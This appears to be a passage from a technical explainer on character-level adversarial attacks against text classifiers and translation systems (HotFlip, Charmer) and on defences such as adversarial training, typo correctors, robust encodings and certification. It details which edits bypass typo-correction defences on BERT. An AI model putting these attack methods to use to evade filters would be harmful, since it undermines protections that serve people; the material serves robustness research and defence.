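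TextAttack's HotFlip recipe swaps whole words, so a 2% success rate roughly reproduces Ebrahimi and colleagues' word-level result and does not measure robustness to typos. Reading ten of the edited texts is enough to tell whether an implementation changes words or characters. For character edits, TextAttack includes DeepWordBug, which relies on queries to the model rather than gradients.

### What to report

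*TextAttack* (2020), the paper that introduced the library, divides an attack into a goal, constraints, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method. Changing any of them can change the result. Against a BERT classifier with a defence against typos, Charmer's success rate rose from 0.96% to 98.09% when Abad Rocamora and colleagues lifted a single constraint, which had limited it to lowercase English letters. A report of a character-edit test should therefore state:

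- the model, its numerical precision, all preprocessing, and its accuracy on unedited texts
- the number of texts, how the tester chose them, and how many the attack succeeded on, failed on or didn't finish
- what counts as a success, including any required confidence
- the allowed edits, the alphabet, any protected words, and the word list behind any dictionary rule
- the budget, whether a swap counts as one edit or two, and the success rate at each number of edits
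- the implementation and version, the search settings, and the numbers of forward and backward passes
- the results of random edits and of a query-based attack on the same texts
- how readers labelled the clean and attacked versions, and whether they noticed the edits
- a random sample of edited texts, including failures

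## Using the edits to train and test defences

Adversarial training adds attacked texts to a model's training data. At each step, the developer runs the attack on a batch of texts against the current model, then trains the model on the edited texts with their original labels. The developer must generate new edits each time because edits that fooled an earlier version of the model may no longer fool the current one. The attack therefore runs once per text in every epoch (one pass through the training data).

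Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their AG's News classifier on 108,000 texts for up to 25 epochs, or up to 2.7 million attacks. The table shows the estimated time for the attacks alone, assuming 200-character texts, 20 edits per text, a thousand forward passes per second, and a backward pass that takes as long as two forward passes.

| Attack | Passes per text | Time for 2.7 million attacks |
|---|---|---|
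| Greedy search with true losses | 280,000 forward | 24 years |
| Gradient beam search, width ten | 200 forward, 200 backward | 19 days |
| One-shot gradient attack | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2.3 hours |

### Training on flips from one backward pass

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained with the one-shot attack, which applies the best flips from a single gradient all at once. They flipped 20% of each text's characters, a share they tuned on held-out texts, and left out insertions and deletions, which take longer to score. They also tested the trained models with flips only, but chose those flips with beam search.

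For comparison, one model was trained on random flips and another on noise added directly to the character vectors. The table's last column is calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Error on clean texts | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| Noise on character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| Random flips | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
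| Gradient-chosen flips | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

Random flips helped very little, probably because they rarely fool this classifier, so training on them changes it little. Noise helped more, but it moves the vectors to points that don't correspond to any character, so part of the training goes into resisting inputs that no text can produce. Gradient-chosen flips produce real text that is difficult for the model to classify.

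The classifier also misclassified 47 fewer of the 7,600 clean texts. A difference that small could come from chance variation between training runs, but there is no sign that the training made the classifier worse on clean text.

After this training, beam search still succeeded on 69% of the texts, a rate that Ebrahimi and colleagues consider unacceptable. The model was trained only on flips that look harmful from the unedited text, while beam search also finds flips that become harmful only after an earlier flip. Training can also reduce the gradient at the unedited text without making the edits harmless. Ebrahimi and colleagues point to the same problem with images, where the strongest attacks are too slow to train on but defeat models trained on weaker attacks.

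### Training a translation system

To train their translation systems on edited text, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou used their one-shot variant, which applies the best edit to every word. Training took three times as long as normal. This fits three rounds of forward and backward passes per batch: one to compute the attack's gradient, one to train on the clean text and one to train on the edited text. Reusing the clean text's backward pass for the attack could probably remove one of the three rounds.

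The attack used flips, insertions, deletions and swaps in the proportions found in collections of real typos. These four operations accounted for 64% of the real typos in Czech, 70% in French and 80% in German. The systems also had to train on clean text to keep scoring well on it.

The table gives BLEU scores for German-to-English translation, where higher is better. "Scrambled" means the letters of each word are in random order. The mixed training combines gradient-chosen edits with scrambled words and real typos.

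| Training | Clean | Real typos | Keyboard typos | Scrambled | Random edits | Gradient edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31.81 | 17.24 | 10.36 | 4.20 | 6.78 | 5.50 |
| Real typos | 24.89 | 32.14 | 10.22 | 4.61 | 7.53 | 5.99 |
| Random edits | 28.27 | 20.22 | 23.84 | 6.29 | 27.35 | 10.79 |
| Gradient edits | 31.81 | 21.72 | 26.23 | 7.75 | 27.38 | 26.51 |
| Mixed | 31.54 | 31.11 | 23.91 | 28.95 | 26.38 | 25.06 |

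Training on gradient-chosen edits protected the system against both gradient-chosen and random edits, without reducing its performance on clean text. Training on random edits gave much less protection against gradient-chosen ones.

The last column exaggerates this difference, however. When a system had trained on some other kind of noise, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou added that noise to the test text before applying the gradient edits, so the system had to translate text that was damaged twice. For the system trained on gradient edits, they applied the edits to clean text. Even so, the system trained on random edits scored 16.6 points lower with the gradient edits than with random edits alone, while the system trained on gradient edits scored only 5.3 points lower with them than on clean text.

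The test also used the same one-shot attack as the training. The result for the news classifier suggests that a beam search would do considerably more damage.

Gradient edits were a poor substitute for real typos in training. Training on gradient edits raised the score on real typos by 4.5 points. Training on real typos raised it by 14.9 points but lowered the score on clean text by 6.9. The mixed training avoided most of that loss and had the best average score in all three languages, so a developer who expects ordinary typos should include some in the training data.

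### Training BERT with a query-based attack

BERT's tokenizer blocks the gradient that the HotFlip shortcut needs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead used their query-based attack, Charmer, with a limit of one edit per text, to train BERT on film reviews from SST-2. Finding that edit takes about 1,330 forward passes for an average test sentence, but most of them can run in a batch, and the training lasted one epoch. The training objective, TRADES, combines the usual loss on clean text with a penalty for changing the prediction when the text is edited.

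They compared this with training on TextGrad, which replaces whole tokens. The results for the two adversarially trained models are averages over five runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one character edit | Success of word substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| Charmer, one edit | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training with Charmer raised accuracy under a one-character attack from 33% to 69% and lowered accuracy on clean text by five points. It did not improve robustness to word substitution. Training with TextGrad helped against word substitution but not against character edits.

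This test allowed only one edit, as in training. Charmer causes the undefended BERT to misclassify every review that BERT originally classified correctly, usually with one or two edits, so the trained model should also be tested against two and three edits before anyone relies on it.

Pruthi and colleagues had much less success with adversarial training of BERT. Accuracy after one edit rose only from 45.8% to 47.0%, and after two edits it fell from 24.6% to 20.2%. They repeatedly fine-tuned the model on randomly selected edits that fooled its current version. The model learned the training examples well but failed on edits to new words. The two papers used different training objectives and different sets of edits, and neither tests which difference explains the gap.

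### Correcting typos before classification

Pruthi and colleagues preferred to put a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The recogniser takes a sentence that may contain typos and predicts the intended word at each position, and the classifier receives only these predictions. One recogniser can serve several classifiers, and it can be trained on ordinary sentences with artificial typos, without labelled texts.

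The recogniser represents each word by three blocks of 66 numbers, with one number per character in the alphabet. The first block is a one-hot vector for the first letter, the second is a one-hot vector for the last letter, and the third counts the letters in between without recording their order. Swapping inner letters therefore doesn't change the representation, which is the same for "movie" and "mvoie". A small recurrent network reads these representations in both directions and predicts each word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

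Rare words are often missing from that vocabulary, and the recogniser then predicts "unknown". Pruthi and colleagues tried three alternatives: leaving the word unchanged, passing it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,000 words, or replacing it with a neutral word such as "a". The table shows the results for BERT on film reviews.

| Unknown words | Words recognised wrongly | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits |
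|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recogniser | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Pass on unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Ask a larger recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Replacing unknown words with "a" made the most recognition errors but gave the most robust classifier. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity:

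sensitivity = number of different outputs / number of different edits

If 100 typos in a word produce 30 different outputs, the attacker can choose the most harmful of 30 inputs to the classifier. If nearly all the typos produce "a", the attacker can do little more than remove the word. The number of different outputs is averaged over many sentences.

The same defence raised a purely character-level classifier's accuracy from 32.6% to 55.2% after one edit, and from 14.0% to 48.4% after two. But replacing unknown words can also damage clean text. The recogniser changed some correctly spelled names, which lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

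A recogniser blocks the gradient, as a tokenizer does, because it passes on a word from a list. If HotFlip fails against a classifier defended this way, the missing gradient may be the only reason. Pruthi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing with queries instead of gradients.

### Robust encodings and their restrictions

*Robust Encodings* (2020) describes a defence that trains the classifier on codes instead of words. A fixed function assigns the codes so that a word and its likely typos usually share one. A word's allowed typos map to only a few codes, so a tester can list every encoded version of a text that those typos could produce and run the classifier on each one. This gives a guarantee even for BERT, but only against the allowed typos. The classifier also cannot distinguish words that share a code, which makes it less accurate.

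The original tests of both defences limited the attacker to a narrow set of edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues identify five restrictions:

- The attacker may not edit the same word twice.
- The first character of a word must stay the same.
- The last character of a word must stay the same.
- Words of fewer than four characters must stay unchanged.
- All edits must use lowercase English letters.

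They then ran Charmer against BERT on film reviews with all five restrictions, with each one lifted in turn, and with none. BERT's clean accuracy was 92.43% undefended, 88.53% with the typo corrector and 83.94% with robust encodings.

| Restrictions | Success against typo corrector | Success against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Repeated edits to a word allowed | 74.09% | 5.46% |
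| Short words allowed | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Last character allowed | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| First character allowed | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Other characters allowed | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who can use characters other than letters can add punctuation or insert a space, which splits a word in two. The recogniser is vulnerable to changes in the first and last letters because it gives each of them its own block of numbers, and because the typos it was trained on changed only inner letters.

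Without the restrictions, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to fool BERT with the typo corrector and 1.47 to fool BERT alone, so the corrector gave no protection against this attacker. The restrictions help keep every word readable, but a spammer has no reason to follow them.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising than typo correction. Their results don't allow a direct comparison, though, because Charmer could make up to ten edits against the typo defences but only one against the adversarially trained model.

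### What HotFlip missed

An attack may fail only because it missed an edit that would have worked. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens by allowing so few edits that they could try every combination. The attacker could replace up to three characters, each with a single permitted neighbour on the keyboard.

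For a text with M replaceable characters, this gives

1 + M + M(M − 1)/2 + M(M − 1)(M − 2)/6

texts to check, including the original. The longest film review in the test had 1,436,026. The longest AG's News text would have had about 62 million, so for news texts Huang and colleagues stopped at two edits.

The table shows the accuracy of a small character-level convolutional network on film reviews with up to three edits.

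| Training | Clean | After HotFlip | After trying every edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |

Testing a model with the same attack used to train it can be very misleading. Two-thirds of the reviews that the HotFlip-trained model classified correctly were still vulnerable, but HotFlip found only about 8% of these, compared with about 62% of the vulnerable reviews for the normally trained model. A tester who used only HotFlip would therefore conclude that training on it had almost solved the problem.

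The gap was smaller on AG's News, where the model trained on HotFlip edits kept 85.5% accuracy under the HotFlip attack and 81.6% under the full search. Fewer edits and longer texts may both have contributed.

HotFlip missed some simple edits. It failed on the review "you've seen them a million times", although changing "seen" to "sern" turned the prediction from negative to positive. The rules allow only 26 single edits to this sentence, so trying them all would have taken 26 forward passes.

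### Checking all edits with intervals

Certification replaces the search with a proof that no allowed edit changes the prediction. Huang and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest values each unit in the network could take after any allowed edit. The text is safe if the correct category's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other category.

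The calculation goes through the network layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2p − 3q, where p lies between 1 and 2 and q between 0 and 1. Its lowest possible value is 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1, and its highest is 2 × 2 − 3 × 0 = 4. A ReLU then changes the interval from [−1, 4] to [0, 4].

The hard part is to describe the allowed edits to the first layer. If every character vector gets its own interval, the bounds also cover texts in which all the characters have changed at once, and the calculation can rarely prove anything. Huang and colleagues solved this with a simple piece of geometry. Let x₀ be the table of character vectors for the original text, and let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the changes made by three edits at different positions. Then

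x₀ + v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = ⅓(x₀ + 3v₁) + ⅓(x₀ + 3v₂) + ⅓(x₀ + 3v₃)

The text with three edits is therefore the average of three points, each containing one edit stretched to three times its size. We can cover all combinations by running the original text and each stretched single edit through the first layer and recording the lowest and highest value of every unit. For a review with 205 replaceable characters, this takes 206 first-layer calculations instead of 1,436,026 complete forward passes.

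The bounds always contain the true values but can be much too wide, because they are calculated as if each unit varied independently. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the interval calculation puts it between −1 and 1. So a text that fails the check may still be safe. Huang and colleagues found the bounds very loose for normally trained networks.

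The network was trained to have tight interval bounds. Part of the training loss came from the worst scores that the intervals allowed, and the weight of that part rose from zero to 75% during training. On film reviews, the network's accuracy was 74.2% on clean text and 73.1% after a search over every combination of up to three edits. Its clean accuracy was about five points lower than with HotFlip training, but its worst-case accuracy was almost three times as high.

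These results are for shallow convolutional networks, and the bounds are likely to loosen with more layers. The method also covers only replacements, because insertions and deletions change the length of the text.

### A certificate for insertions and deletions

Abad Rocamora and colleagues covered all three operations with LipsLev, a method built on their theorem that one edit can change the margin between two categories' scores by at most a constant C. For a network with one convolutional layer,

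C = M(characters) × M(filters) × M(output)

M(characters) is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors, whichever is greater. The length covers insertions and deletions, which add or remove a vector, and the distance covers substitutions. M(filters) is the sum of the sizes of the filter weights at each position in the window, since a character passes through every position as the window slides. M(output) is the size of the difference between the two categories' output weights. Each additional convolutional layer contributes another factor.

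The number of edits that a text can certainly withstand is its certified radius:

certified radius = margin / C, rounded down

Only the smallest value across the wrong categories counts. If the margin is 2.5 and C is 1, no combination of two insertions, deletions or substitutions can change the prediction. The calculation takes a single forward pass.

This formula is useless for an ordinary network. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues used normal training on film reviews, C ranged from 129 to 2,850, depending on how they measured the size of vectors, and they couldn't certify any of the texts. They therefore divided each layer's output by a factor specific to that layer during training, which keeps C at 1 or below.

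The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy after the Charmer attack and after trying every possible edit. For each dataset, it shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. IMDB consists of longer film reviews, and the fake-news results come from only 50 texts.

| Dataset | Clean | Charmer, 1 edit | Every edit, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Charmer, 2 edits | Certified, 2 edits |
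|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 74.80% | 62.20% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.26% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |
| Fake news | 98.00% | 92.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

With one edit, Charmer came within 0.2 percentage points of the true worst case on every dataset. A good query-based attack can therefore be a very accurate test, at least for one edit on networks trained to limit the effect of each character. With two edits, trying every combination was too slow, so the true worst-case accuracy on AG's News is known only to lie between 13.93% and 46.47%.

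The certificate comes with a large loss of accuracy on unedited texts. The certified AG's News model misclassified 25% of them, compared with 8% for the undefended HotFlip classifier and 12% for the network that Huang and colleagues trained with intervals. That network's guarantee covered a much narrower range of edits, though. One edit could turn an AG's News text into at most 722 variants under their keyboard rule, but up to 85,686 when the edit could be any insertion, deletion or substitution.

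Longer texts were easier to certify. On AG's News, certified texts averaged 259 characters and the others 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. The architecture may also contribute, because the network sums its outputs over all positions. A longer text can therefore have a larger margin, while the limit on the effect of one edit stays the same regardless of length.

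LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per news text, while trying every possible one-character edit took 29 seconds. For a one-off test of 1,000 texts, the full search would take about eight hours and give the exact answer for one edit. LipsLev's faster certificate is therefore mainly useful for larger edit budgets or for checking texts as they arrive.

LipsLev doesn't cover BERT or Llama. There is no known limit on how much one character edit can change a tokenizer's output vectors, and the standard Transformer has no finite constant C.
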